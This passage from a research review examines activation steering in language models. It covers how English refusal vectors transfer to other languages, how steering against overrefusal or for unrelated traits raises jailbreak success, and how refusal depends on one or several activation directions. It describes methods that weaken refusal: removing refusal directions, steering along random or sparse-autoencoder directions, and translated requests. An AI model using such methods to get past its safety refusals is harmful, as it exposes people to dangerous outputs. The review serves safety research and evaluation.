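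Oppong and colleagues did not test steering, and an English vector may still work in a language with a low retained component. In Bashkir, which had almost no overlap with English at the steering layer, the English vector more than halved compliance. The overlap shows whether harmful requests in a language trigger refusal by themselves. Adding the vector triggers refusal artificially, which can work as long as later layers still respond to the English direction.

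### Why translated requests still get through

If languages share a refusal direction, it is odd that translated requests so often succeed. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which weakens the signal that triggers refusal. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For each activation, if a is its average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other group, the score is

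s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In Llama, English scored 0.50, while German, Thai and Chinese scored between 0.22 and 0.24.

Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation. It scored 0.32 in Llama, better than German, although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen shows the same reversal. The scores in Ivanova's larger Qwen model fit the explanation better, falling from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.10 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

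The silhouette score measures separation in every direction, but refusal depends mainly on one. Harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts could therefore be well separated and still both fall short of the point where the model refuses. Measuring both groups' positions along the refusal direction would test this.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence from a second vector, the average difference in activations between harmful prompts the model complied with and those it refused. In each of six languages, subtracting this vector made the model refuse at least 75% of the prompts it had previously complied with. Some of these groups of prompts were tiny. For example, Gemma had complied with only about eight in German. The six languages did not include Yoruba.

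### One strength for several languages

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, applied English refusal vectors to five African languages and Arabic. The method raises each activation to a minimum position along the vector and leaves it alone if it is already higher. The useful minimum varied from 2 in Llama 3 8B to 70 in Qwen2.5 7B. At 70, the results for Qwen were:

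| Language | Harmful requests refused, unsteered | Change with steering | Harmless requests refused, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 0.02 | +0.49 | 0.06 |
| Hausa | 0.04 | +0.51 | 0.50 |
| Igbo | 0.22 | +0.38 | 0.10 |
| Yoruba | 0.01 | +0.35 | 0.24 |
| Swahili | 0.02 | +0.11 | 0.12 |
| Arabic | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

Igala and Hausa gained about the same amount, but in Hausa the steered model refused half of the harmless requests too.

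These figures should be read with caution. Faruna checked 128 replies by hand and found that most of the smaller models' apparent refusals only expressed uncertainty about the language. The paper also reports that steering failed in Arabic for every model, but it lists a gain of 0.21 for Llama 3 8B. That gain is impossible, because the model already refused 90% of Arabic requests and could gain at most 0.10.

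### Truthfulness

No one seems to have published a test of a truthfulness vector built in one language and applied to TruthfulQA in another, although the translations needed for one exist. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) translated TruthfulQA into eight languages and had three native speakers vote on each translation, with an average accuracy of 96.4% before corrections. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) provides professional translations into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. It found smaller differences in truthfulness between languages than expected, but it compared unsteered models.

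The closest steering study is *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), which tested ways to make a 12-billion-parameter model's answers to English prompts agree with its answers in three other languages. Adding context to the prompt worked well. Difference-in-means steering could change results on the study's own benchmark, but according to the paper, the effect is unlikely to carry over broadly.

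Several studies test whether a classifier for truth works across languages. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that the two directions it uses to separate true from false statements also work in German. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise questions that rest on a false premise. At the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe trained on English was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer lost less accuracy when applied to other languages.

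It is unclear what this implies for steering because, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out, a model may not use the information that a probe detects. A probe's failure is equally hard to interpret, because a change of language may shift every activation by a constant d. This changes the probe's output from w·h + b to w·h + w·d + b and can push many activations across the threshold. A steering vector has no threshold, so the same shift need not affect it. Consistent with such a shift, Xiao and colleagues found that simple linear corrections closed much of the gap between languages.

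Telling the models that a question might contain a false premise raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 20% to 44% in Vietnamese, but only from 8% to 12% in Khmer and from 1% to 2% in Lao. A truthfulness vector might have the same limitation, since it can't help much when a model barely understands the question.

### Syllogisms and output language

In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) tested steering built from English on logical arguments in nine other languages. A probe first classifies the argument as valid or invalid, and their most reliable method then moves the activation towards the average for that class. Depending on the model, average accuracy outside English rose from 58–67% to 72–83%.

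When the probe's prediction was correct, the steered model answered correctly at least 97% of the time, so steering largely made the model repeat the probe's prediction. The English probe's accuracy fell from 92–97% in English to 81–92% in the other languages, which limits the accuracy of the whole method. More elaborate learned corrections sometimes failed to transfer. For Mistral, when the probe was correct, one such correction produced the right answer 92% of the time in English but 48% in the other languages. The main averages combine German and Spanish with Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, so they don't show how well the method worked in low-resource languages.

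*CLaS-Bench* (2026) covers more languages, with the same 70 questions in all 32 languages, but it tests whether steering can make a model reply in a chosen language. A steering vector can do this without affecting whether the reply is true or safe.

### Translation, judges and comprehension

A bad translation can make a vector look ineffective. If 20 of 100 harmful requests become harmless in translation, a model that handles every request correctly will still appear to comply with 20% of the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues checked their translations by translating them back into English and scoring how closely the meaning matched the originals. Dutch scored 91 out of 100, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72. These scores don't show whether an error arose in the first translation or in the translation back into English. Ivanova reviewed the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi and was least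 confident about Bashkir, so some of the apparent compliance in Bashkir may come from garbled requests.

Judges can hide a real effect too. Suppose a judge recognises a share s of true refusals and wrongly labels a share f of other replies as refusals. If steering doesn't change either share,

measured gain = (s − f) × true gain

With f at 0.05, a true gain of 0.60 would be measured as 0.54 in a language where the judge recognises 95% of refusals, and as 0.39 where it recognises 70%. A change of language can weaken safeguards designed around English, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Translating replies before judging them, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids some of the judge's language-dependent errors but adds the translator's errors.

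The method of counting refusals may greatly affect the results. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused about 84% of harmful requests in Arabic, while Faruna reports 11% for unsteered Qwen2.5 7B. The two used different prompts, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Until native speakers label a sample of the replies, Faruna's finding that steering backfires in Arabic is weak evidence against transfer.

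Poor comprehension has a less predictable effect. Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, so a confused and useless answer looks like a failure of the safeguard. Faruna's smaller models showed the opposite error, because when a model replied that it was unsure of the language, the reply counted as a refusal. On factual questions, a model may lack the knowledge in that language. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) reports that 85% of answers were free of hallucination in English and 24% in low-resource languages, even with larger models and more training data. The reading check suggested for Base64 would work here too, with the unsteered model explaining each request in English.

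## Attack tests on models that are being steered

The experiments so far tested whether a steering vector keeps its own effect when the input changes, but a vector that does can still weaken another safeguard. Vectors that make a model more compliant have almost always made jailbreaks more successful, even when the steered model still refuses most plainly worded harmful requests. Some vectors unrelated to safety also make jailbreaks more successful, and a few make them less successful.

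### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested steering to reduce overrefusal and steering to make a model keep to a text supplied with the question. They call steering specific if it changes only the target behaviour, and measure three kinds of specificity.

| Kind | Steering against overrefusal | Steering towards a supplied text |
|---|---|---|
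| General: unrelated abilities survive | Fluency, MMLU, school mathematics | The same |
| Control: a closely related behaviour survives | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Correct answers when there is no text |
| Robust: the related behaviour survives a changed input | Safe replies to the same requests inside jailbreaks | Correct answers when the text is irrelevant |

For each measure, they report the steered score minus the unsteered score. This is calculated the same way as the steering gain, but for behaviours that steering should not change, so the ideal value is zero.

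The comparison covered five methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The two familiar ones are difference-in-means steering and steering along a linear probe's direction. A third trains the steering vector directly to make the desired replies more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines that training with a probe. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, finds a direction for mistaken refusals, subtracts the part it shares with the direction for justified refusals, then removes the remaining direction from the model's activations.

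Each method learned from 256 examples. For overrefusal, Goyal and Daumé used another 100 examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the widest gap in compliance between harmless and harmful requests. None of these prompts were jailbreaks, so the setup resembles that of a careful developer who doesn't know which attacks to expect.

### Steering against overrefusal

For the attack test, Goyal and Daumé combined 25 published jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 attacks per setting. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classified the replies. The table shows percentages, with ranges across the five methods, each trained with an explicit safety constraint.

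| Model | Harmless requests answered: unsteered → steered | Unsafe replies to plain harmful requests | Unsafe replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 88–94 | 3 → 2–13 | 45 → 64–75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 88–94 | 12 → 7–15 | 40 → 45–58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 84–100 | 5 → 4–13 | 8 → 16–23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72–81 | 8 → 4 | 40 → 50–56 |

Jailbreaks succeeded more often with steering in all 20 combinations of model and method. Goyal and Daumé describe the loss in Llama 3.1 8B as a 35–55% drop in robustness. Since 55% of the model's replies were safe before steering, this is a drop of 19 to 30 percentage points.

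Within each model, the methods that answered more harmless requests tended to lose more against jailbreaks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe gained the most on harmless requests (10 points) and lost the most against jailbreaks (30 points). Steering mostly preserved general abilities. The main exception was the directly trained vector on Qwen2.5 7B, which lowered the MMLU score from 62% to 33%.

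They conclude that steering preserves refusal of plain harmful requests but not of disguised ones. For the two Llama models, however, the difference may be partly due to their higher rate of safe replies to plain requests before steering. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of a safe reply by 1.2 on every prompt. A model that replies safely 97% of the time would drop to 91%, and one that replies safely 55% of the time would drop to 27%. The actual figures for difference-in-means steering on Llama 3.1 8B are 93% and 27%. Steering may therefore have weakened refusal almost as much on plain requests as on jailbreaks, but changed few replies to plain requests because the model started so far from the threshold for an unsafe reply. This doesn't explain the Gemma results, because its replies to plain requests became slightly safer while jailbreaks succeeded more often.

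A test on plain harmful requests is a poor guide to a steered model's safety under attack. With difference-in-means steering, Llama 3.1 8B lost four points on plain harmful requests and 28 points under attack.

### An explicit safety constraint

The constraint adds harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, to the examples of desired behaviour. Partial orthogonalisation has a constraint built in, and Goyal and Daumé trained the other four methods with and without one.

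The constraint gave no protection with difference-in-means steering. Safety against jailbreaks fell by 28 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 16 or 17 in Qwen, with or without the constraint. In Llama 3.2 3B it fell further with the constraint (15 points) than without it (9 points). With the directly trained vector, the constraint reduced the drop in safety from 32 to 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and from 22 to 5 in Qwen. But it also reduced the gain on harmless requests from 10 points to 4 in both models, so much of the extra safety may have come from less effective steering.

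The constraint's weakness is probably that its training examples are all plain harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks move a request's activations towards those of harmless requests, so a vector trained to keep the model refusing plain harmful requests may not keep it refusing disguised ones. Adding jailbreaks to the training examples is the obvious remedy, but Goyal and Daumé warn that it may not work against new attacks.

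### Steering towards a supplied text

The second experiment uses factual questions, each with a short text that contradicts what the model learned in training. Steering succeeds if the model gives the answer in the text. To test robustness, Goyal and Daumé wrote texts on the right topic that don't answer the question. For example, a question about the 1994 college basketball champions came with a statement about the 1996 champions. The figures show how often, in percent, the model gave the expected answer, which is the text's answer in the first column and the model's original answer in the other two.

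| Model | Contradicting text: unsteered → steered | No text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52–57 | 49 → 43–52 | 46 → 21–25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 76–82 | 42 → 39–47 | 25 → 1–8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 60–67 | 32 → 25–32 | 22 → 4–8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 63–69 | 18 → 14–20 | 14 → 1–4 |

When given an irrelevant text, three of the four models lost most of their correct answers. This is unsurprising, because the training examples rewarded the model for answering from whatever text it was given, and the safety constraint covered only questions with no text. None of the examples included a text that the model should ignore.

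The scoring may exaggerate how often the models were misled. It counts only exact matches with the original answer, so a model would score zero for saying the text doesn't contain the answer, which is unhelpful but not false. Even so, this failure could matter more in daily use than the jailbreak result, because it can happen without an attacker. Systems that look up documents before answering often retrieve something on the right topic that doesn't answer the question.

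### Vectors for other purposes

Four more studies look for side effects of steering on safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) audits difference-in-means vectors for traits such as openness, self-awareness and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) considers steering by a developer who wants fewer refusals of harmless requests, or replies in JSON. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measures side effects on 17 datasets without jailbreaks. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tests steering along random directions and features from a sparse autoencoder.

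| Study | Aim of steering | Models | Test | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Daumé | Less overrefusal | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 2B | 25 jailbreak prompts on 100 requests | Attack success up 5 to 30 points |
| | Keeping to a supplied text | The same | Irrelevant texts | Correct answers down 10 to 25 points |
| Li, Fastowski and colleagues | Personality, beliefs, other traits | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 3B to 32B | 100 requests, plain and with two template attacks | Attack success up by as much as 57 points or down by as much as 50 |
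| Xiong and colleagues | More compliance | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B | 400 requests, plain and with the CoP attack | Llama 3, plain: 2% → 38.5%; Llama 2, CoP: 77% → 95% |
| | JSON output | The same | The same | Llama 2, plain: 0% → 11.5%; CoP: 77% → 88.75% |
| Siu and colleagues | More harmful compliance, less hallucination, less bias | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 17 datasets, no jailbreaks | Largest side effects on social behaviour and moral or political judgement; reasoning changed by under 2 points |
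| Korznikov and colleagues | None (random directions) | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 100 plain harmful requests | Harmful compliance of 17% and 10% |
| | Sparse autoencoder features | Llama 3.1 8B | The same | Harmful compliance of 11% |

Li, Fastowski and colleagues report the extremes in their audit as 57% and 50%, but these are percentage points, calculated by subtracting the unsteered attack success rate from the steered one. A fall of 50 points is possible only where attacks already succeeded at least half the time. Typical changes were much smaller. The audit used two template attacks, and the average size of the change, ignoring direction, was taken across vectors and strengths. Under prefix injection, it ranged from 1.4 points in Qwen2.5 3B to 20.6 in Qwen2.5 14B. Under refusal suppression, it ranged from 3.3 to 17.9 points, and on plain requests from 1.5 to 4.2. Each test had 100 requests,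 so one point is a single reply and the smallest of these averages could be mostly noise.

### Whether steering multiplies the effect of an attack

Li, Fastowski and colleagues conclude that steering amplifies jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues conclude the same and call steering a "force multiplier", but their results don't show multiplication. In one set of runs on Llama 3 8B, compliance steering raised the attack success rate by 32 points on plain requests (from 4% to 36%) but by only 20 points under the CoP attack (from 73% to 93%). JSON steering on Llama 2 7B added about 12 points with or without the attack.

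A simpler explanation is that steering and attacks both push the model towards complying, and their effects add up. A given amount of steering would then change the most replies when the attack alone succeeds about half the time, and few when the model already refuses or complies almost every time. This would explain why the audit found small changes on plain requests and large ones under template attacks. It might also explain why the audit's larger Qwen models mostly changed more than the 3B version, since attacks succeeded less often on them before steering, which left more room for the success rate to rise.

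Combining steering with an attack is no less dangerous if their effects only add. In the audit's most striking example, Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4% of plain harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered with a self-awareness vector. Adding a simple attack to the steering raised the rate to 80%. The example doesn't include the rate for the attack alone, so we can't tell how much steering contributed to the 80%.

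Xiong and colleagues also tried two other automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, on Llama 2 7B. Compliance steering raised the success rate from 10% to 20% for PAIR and from 20% to 34% for TAP, while JSON steering raised the rates to 14% and 26%. These tests used only 50 requests, so each increase represents two to seven extra successes. The results are consistent with the larger CoP test but add little evidence.

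### The purpose of the vector

A vector meant to increase compliance may also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues built their compliance vector by finding the direction that separates refusals from compliant replies and reversing its sign. The training requests were all harmless, but the vector still suppressed refusal. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% but raised compliance with plain harmful requests by 36.5 percentage points.

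Their choice of steering strength probably made the damage worse. They looked for a setting that kept ordinary replies at their original quality and also had a low refusal rate on harmful questions, though a developer would want that rate to stay high. They tuned the strength on Llama 3 8B and used it for all three models.

JSON steering is a better test of whether steering for an unrelated purpose can do harm. In all three models, it raised the share of valid JSON replies, by 6 to 13 points, and lowered refusal of plain harmful requests. The size of the drop in refusal is uncertain. On a separate set of harmful questions, Gemma 7B's refusal rate fell from 85% to 70% according to one automatic judge and from 90% to 85% according to another. The gap between the judges was even larger for Llama 3 8B, whose refusal rate without steering was 25% according to one and 86% according to the other.

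It is also unclear whether steering or the JSON format causes the harm. A reply that begins with a JSON bracket can't begin with an apology, so an ordinary instruction to answer in JSON might weaken refusal just as much. Xiong and colleagues compare the steered model with the original one, so a third condition, with the instruction but no steering, would help separate the two causes.

For truthfulness, the closest evidence comes from Siu and colleagues, who steered three models to hallucinate less. They summarise the side effects of each vector as the root-mean-square change on all the datasets outside the target behaviour:

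entanglement = √( average of (steered score − unsteered score)² )

The measure treats improvements and losses alike, and it can hide a serious failure in one area. If refusal of harmful requests fell by 40 points and 15 other scores stayed the same, entanglement would be only √(1600/16) = 10 points.

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against answers that contradict a supplied text left the model partly jailbroken and far more biased, even with conditional steering, which is supposed to act only on relevant prompts. Siu and colleagues say that successful hallucination steering generally has minimal side effects, so this result may be specific to one model and setting, but it is still a reason to run jailbreak tests on truthfulness vectors. Goyal and Daumé tested their faithfulness vectors with irrelevant texts but not with jailbreaks.

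The benefits of hallucination steering were often small too. Siu and colleagues divide each vector's effect on its target by the vector's entanglement. For hallucination, 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method had a ratio below 1, and four of those ratios were negative. A negative ratio must mean that steering made hallucination worse, because entanglement can't be negative, though Siu and colleagues interpret it as side effects outweighing the improvement.

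Influence in the other direction was more widespread. Steering the models to answer harmful requests changed nearly every other behaviour measured, including sycophancy and accuracy on TruthfulQA. It made Llama 3.1 8B much more toxic and much less moral, but these effects were negligible in Qwen2.5 7B.

The purpose of steering can also be a misleading guide to how it affects attack success. In the audit by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, steering towards openness generally raised attack success, while steering towards coordinating with other AI systems surprisingly lowered it.

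### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues propose that a vector's effect on safety depends on how far it points along or against the refusal direction. They built that direction by difference in means, calculated its cosine similarity with each steering vector, and compared this with the vector's effect on attack success under prefix injection:

slope = (attack success at strength 1.5 − attack success at strength −1.5) / 3

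In five of the six models, the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the change in attack success, so vectors that pointed against refusal made attacks more successful. Based on the fitted line for Qwen2.5 32B, a cosine of −0.1 adds about 19 points of attack success per unit of steering strength, or 29 points at strength 1.5. Qwen2.5 3B showed no relationship (a correlation of 0.15).

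These correlations are very high, but each rests on few vectors. The p-value of 0.696 for Qwen2.5 3B implies about nine. The vectors also tend to fall into two groups, one steering toward refusal and one away from it, and the correlation across two well-separated groups will be high even if the fitted line predicts little within each group. Li, Fastowski and colleagues report these figures for prefix injection because it showed the clearest effect. They did not test the prediction on vectors left out of the fit.

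They also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, because the fitted line was steeper for them. Cosine similarity ignores length, however. How far steering moves an activation along the refusal direction is

shift = α · ‖v‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. At strength 1, a vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.1 moves the activation by −1.0, while one of length 2 with a cosine of −0.3 moves it by only −0.6. If the vectors from larger models are longer, the line will be steeper even if those models are no more sensitive. Using the shift instead of the cosine would give a fairer comparison.

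To test for a causal link, they removed the overlapping part of each vector before steering:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length one. If the overlap caused most of the harm, removing it should have made the vectors nearly neutral. In the five models where the correlation held, the average change in attack success shrank by only 15 to 25%. For Qwen2.5 14B under prefix injection it went from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap therefore contributes to the harm, but three quarters or more of the average effect remains without it.

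Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions and they removed only one, or that later layers recreate what they removed. Both explanations are plausible. If vectors that oppose the measured direction also tend to oppose the unmeasured ones, their overlap with the measured direction would predict harm very well but cause only part of it. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also finds that removing any single known direction is not enough to isolate the harmful part of a vector. It reports that the harmful and useful parts can still be separated, which would mean that developers don't have to choose between steering and safety.

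For now, overlap is most useful as an early warning. A developer can calculate it before using a vector, and a strongly negative value is a good reason not to use that vector. A value near zero is much weaker evidence that the vector is safe, as the results for random directions show.

### The strength of the push

When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B along 1,000 random directions, it complied with 17% of plain harmful requests, even though a random direction has almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Compliance ranged from 6% to 27% depending on the type of request.

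Steering strength was set as a multiple of the average activation length, and this test used an extreme value, with an added vector twice as long as the average activation. Because the vector and the activation were nearly perpendicular, their sum was about √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 times as long as the original activation. Later layers rescale activations before processing them, so the original content would have shrunk to about 45% of its usual size. The model may have complied because it could no longer properly detect that the request was harmful, although this is an inference from the geometry.

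Stronger steering did not always increase harmful compliance. On a single test request, harmful compliance in Falcon 3 7B peaked at 4% when the steering vector was as long as the activation, and stronger vectors degraded the text. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so a low rate at high strength may only mean that the replies no longer made sense.

Korznikov and colleagues also claim that sparse autoencoder features are more dangerous than random directions, based on a difference of 2 to 4 points on that single request. In the full test, the features scored lower than random directions (11% against 17%), but they were tested on a different version of Llama and at a different layer, so the comparison doesn't show which is more dangerous.

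The features also matter because developers steer with them in practice. Of 1,000 features, 668 made the model comply with at least 5 of the 100 requests. One of the most harmful, which represents "brand identity", made it comply with 49. Knowing that a feature makes the model comply with one request does little to predict which others it will comply with, so a short safety check can easily miss the problem. If a feature causes failures on 5 requests out of 100, a developer who tries 10 of them at random has a 58% chance of seeing no failure. Korznikov and colleagues also got harmful replies from the brand identity feature through a commercial steering service at its default settings. They give only examples from that test, so the rate of harmful replies at ordinary steering strengths is unknown.

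The other studies used weaker steering and still found harm, so extreme strength isn't needed to cause it. Goyal and Daumé chose strengths to preserve refusal of plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks still succeeded more often. Limiting strength does help, though. Siu and colleagues normally rejected settings that changed the model's predictions too much on harmless prompts, and when they dropped this check, side effects often more than doubled.

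The results suggest that at moderate strength, a steering vector's direction largely determines whether attacks become more or less successful, and its overlap with the refusal direction is the best available predictor of this effect. At very high strength, almost any direction can disrupt refusal. A vector's purpose matters mainly because some purposes, such as reducing refusals, favour vectors that oppose the refusal direction.

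### Vectors that lower attack success

The audit's largest fall in attack success, 50 points, is nearly as big as its largest rise. We should expect this if vectors act mainly by pushing refusal up or down, because reversing a vector's sign reverses the push. For example, if adding a self-awareness vector makes attacks more successful, subtracting it should usually make them less successful. Li, Fastowski and colleagues therefore give too one-sided an account of their own data when they describe steering as a "systematic erosion" of safety.

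Developers can't choose the sign freely, though, because it also determines whether the model shows more or less of the trait. The risk depends on whether the traits people want oppose refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* found a less balanced pattern in Qwen2.5 7B, where attack success rose for every behaviour and attack type tested. The choice of behaviours could explain the difference.

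A lower attack success rate is also not always an improvement. One of the protective vectors in the audit steers the model towards opposing LGBTQ rights, which makes it unsuitable as a safeguard. In the Qwen models, it sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector reduced them. The plain refusal vector in *AlphaSteer* also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

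Gemma 2 2B is a partial exception. With all five of Goyal and Daumé's methods, it answered more harmless requests, and its rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests without a jailbreak fell from 8% to 4%. Steering can therefore reduce wrongful refusals and unsafe replies at once on ordinary prompts, but the same vectors raised the success rate of jailbreaks by 10 to 16 points.

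## Measurements inside the model that explain the failures

Steering can fail on a changed input for at least four reasons. The vector may have captured a surface feature of the prompts that produced it. The change may shift the activation to a region where adding the same vector has a different effect. The behaviour may depend on several directions, while the vector acts along only one. The model may not have understood the input. For refusal, experiments that alter activations directly show that more than one direction matters, and that detecting harm is partly separate from refusing. For truthfulness, most of the evidence comes from probes, which show what information an activation contains but not how the model uses it.

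### Predictions of the four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The vector captured a surface feature | A vector built from perturbed prompts points elsewhere | Correlation for truth; steering runs for the bias towards "Yes" or "No" |
| The same push has a different effect | The steering gain shrinks or reverses on perturbed inputs | Steering runs show the change in gain, but don't trace it to the activation's position |
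| The behaviour depends on several directions | Adding or removing one direction leaves others at work | Interventions on refusal, mostly with plainly worded requests |
| The model did not understand the input | Even a new probe can't separate the two kinds of input | Correlation |

Researchers can help separate these explanations by taking a probe trained on clean prompts and testing it on perturbed ones, then training a new probe on the perturbed prompts. If the old probe fails and the new one works, the information is still there but lies along a different direction. If both fail, the model probably either hasn't computed the answer or represents it in a form the probe can't detect.

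### A vector that stops short of the boundary

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, and the model refuses whenever x + y is above 6. The steering vector is (3, 0), so adding it raises x by 3 and doesn't change y.

| Prompt | Activation | Sum, unsteered | Sum, steered | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, original wording | (2, 2) | 4 | 7 | Refuses |
| Same request, reworded | (2, 0) | 2 | 5 | Complies |
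| Harmless request | (0, 2) | 2 | 5 | Complies |

Steering moves the original request over the boundary but leaves the reworded one short of it, even though the vector has the same effect on both. If the log-odds of refusing equal the sum minus 6, steering raises them by 3 for both wordings. Measuring the activation along the vector would not reveal the problem either, because x goes from 2 to 5 both times. The internal diagnostics in *FaithSteer-BENCH* had a similar limitation, since the shift stayed consistent while the refusal score fell to chance.

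Stronger steering doesn't solve the problem. Adding the same vector to the activations for the reworded request and the harmless one gives equal sums at every strength, so no fixed vector can make the model refuse one request and answer the other.

Now suppose the model refuses when x × y, rather than x + y, is above 6. The effect of the same push then depends on where the request starts. Steering raises the product from 4 to 10 for the original request, but the product for the reworded one stays at 0 however strong the push. For a third wording at (2, −1), the product falls from −2 to −5, so steering makes refusal less likely.

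The model complies with the reworded request under either rule, so we can't tell from its replies which rule applies. We can tell by measuring the steering gain, which stays the same under the first rule and changes under the second. In Le and Le's search, the vectors that worked best on clean questions pushed about 90% of them in the right direction, but only about half after rewording. That fits the second rule better, although some rewordings may have changed the questions' meaning.

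### Refusal as a single direction

Most work on steering refusal builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations for harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at several token positions after the user's text. For each layer and position, they took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of instruction as a candidate direction. They chose the candidate that best stopped refusal when removed and best produced it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

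In all 13 models, removing the chosen direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Because changing the activations changed the replies, this is causal evidence that the direction affects refusal. Some attacks also suppressed this direction.

Even if adding or removing one direction changes whether a model refuses, other directions may also control refusal. Suppose a model refuses when x + y is above 6, where x and y are its activations along two directions. It refuses a harmful request at (4, 4), but removing x lowers the sum from 8 to 4, so the model complies. A researcher who had found only x would see refusal stop when x was removed and appear when enough of x was added. They might conclude that x alone controls refusal, even though y contributes just as much.

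### Several refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They trained each direction rather than averaging activations. They wanted adding the direction to produce refusals, and removing it to stop them without changing replies to harmless requests.

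They then searched for whole regions of directions that meet these conditions. The regions are cones, meaning all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

where the b vectors are perpendicular to one another. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The larger cones were less reliable, especially in small models, where many of the directions sampled from them had little effect on refusal.

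Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this condition, although each new one controlled refusal less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, compliance with harmful requests rose as more of these directions were removed together. Removing four or more raised compliance above the level reached by removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers produced no such increase, which suggests that the independent directions act on different parts of the refusal mechanism.

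The search could have found directions that control refusal but that no ordinary prompt uses. To check, they ran an automated search for text that suppresses one of the independent directions. The text it found lowered that direction's presence, and the resulting attacks worked 36% of the time, so text can affect at least that direction. However, they trained every direction on the same target replies, produced using the difference-in-means direction, so they may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of reply.

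*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. Each type has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. But adding any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing a direction leaves other components of refusal in place. A model may therefore have many routes to refusal that end in a shared mechanism, and a single vector can operate that mechanism without representing every route.

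If the model has several routes to refusal, an input change could weaken one that the steering vector doesn't restore. This explanation would also fit Li, Fastowski and colleagues' suggestion about the harm that remained after they removed one direction. But the experiments that found several directions mainly used plain requests. To confirm the explanation, researchers would need to measure several refusal directions on perturbed prompts, with steering on and off.

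The difference-in-means direction also contains more than refusal. Removing it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points in the seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested. When they removed their trained direction instead, the loss was 40% smaller on average. Part of the link between refusal and truthfulness therefore comes from how researchers build the vector, and a better vector can avoid it.

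### Detecting harm and refusing

A model might refuse because it has detected harm, or because something in the prompt triggers a refusal directly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated these causes in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared two token positions, the last token of the user's text and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds at the end of the user's turn.

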